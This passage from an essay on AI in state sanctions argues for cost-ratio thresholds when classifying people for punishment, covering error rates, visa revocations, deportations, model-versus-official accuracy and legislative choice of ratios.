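The probabilities come from the threshold formula. The review column reflects how little a reviewer adds by rereading the same file, and the delay column follows from option value. The ratios assume that a missed case does one unit of harm in every row, as it might when the authority can still open ordinary proceedings against the person. If a missed case could lead to a massacre, the required probability falls, as in the referral example. The lower threshold can justify holding someone for a few days on weaker evidence, but the table's figures apply again once the person is safely in custody, because the danger is then contained.

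An agency would have to show that it meets these standards. By the rule of three, the last three rows require about 33, 150 and 3,000 verified flags with no errors. The last figure is unattainable in practice. The American death penalty, despite its lawyers and appeals, has an estimated error rate of about 4 percent, so it would fail by a wide margin at a ratio of 1,000. It would also fail at a ratio of 50, which permits an error rate of only 2 percent, so lowering the ratio that far, as a supporter of capital punishment might propose, would not be enough.

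A precise system can still wrongly punish many people if an agency uses it often enough. If 98 percent of 300,000 visa revocations were correct, 6,000 would be mistakes. Agencies should therefore publish the expected number of wrongful sanctions per year alongside the system's precision, and legislators should ask whether they would accept that number if they had to read out the names of the people wrongly punished.

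### If the human alternative is worse

Strict limits on AI can leave decisions to people who make more mistakes. Suppose officials are right about 80 percent of the people they remove from the country, and a model would be right about 95 percent. If a law forbids only the model, 200 of every 1,000 removals will be wrongful instead of 50. The bail research described earlier suggests this is a realistic worry.

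The standard for a sanction should therefore be the same whether a person or a model does the classifying. If the sanction requires 98 percent, neither the officials nor the model may impose it on their own, and the case goes to a hearing. The drawback is that 950 of the 1,000 people the model picked out do belong in the category and will stay longer than they should. Officials must also submit to the same tests as the model. Few agencies have ever reinvestigated a random sample of their staff's decisions, and until they do, there is no good evidence that either people or software are safer.

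An accurate model can prevent many wrongful punishments without having the power to punish anyone. Suppose officials propose the 1,000 removals, 200 of them wrongful, and the model can block any it rates as too likely to be wrong. If it blocks 90 percent of the wrongful removals and 5 percent of the others, 20 wrongful and 760 correct removals go ahead, and precision rises from 80 to 97 percent. This works only to the extent that the model's mistakes differ from the officials', so the model should not be trained to imitate them. Blocked cases can go to a hearing, which makes mistaken blocks fairly easy to correct.

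### Who chooses the cost ratios

The mathematics does not determine whether the number should be 10, 50 or 1,000. The choice depends on how much a society minds punishing the innocent, and more data will not settle people's disagreement about that. An official table might make a political choice look like a scientific finding.

Many cases can be judged without agreeing on exactly how much worse it is to punish an innocent person than to spare a guilty one. MiDAS's computer-only fraud findings had a precision of perhaps 15 percent, so penalising people on that basis is defensible only if a wrongful fraud finding is less than a fifth as bad as a missed cheat. A tattoo counted twice on the Validation Guide gave a 61 percent probability of gang membership on the generous assumptions used earlier. Acting on it is defensible only if imprisoning an innocent man abroad is at most 1.6 times as bad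 as using the ordinary procedure for a guilty one. Hardly anybody would openly defend either position. Someone who thinks the wrongful punishment is 5 times as bad should require an 83 percent probability of guilt, and someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad should require 95 percent. Both programmes fall well below that range, so people with quite different values can agree that they were indefensible.

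Where the ratio does decide the matter, an elected legislature should set it openly. Otherwise, a programmer or contractor sets it by choosing a cut-off, and nobody else notices. But a legislative vote does not sufficiently protect people who cannot vote. Tribe's warning about rulemakers whose constituents seldom face false accusations applies most strongly to noncitizens, who bear nearly all of the errors in visa screening and deportation. Courts would still have to enforce a minimum that the legislature could raise but not lower.
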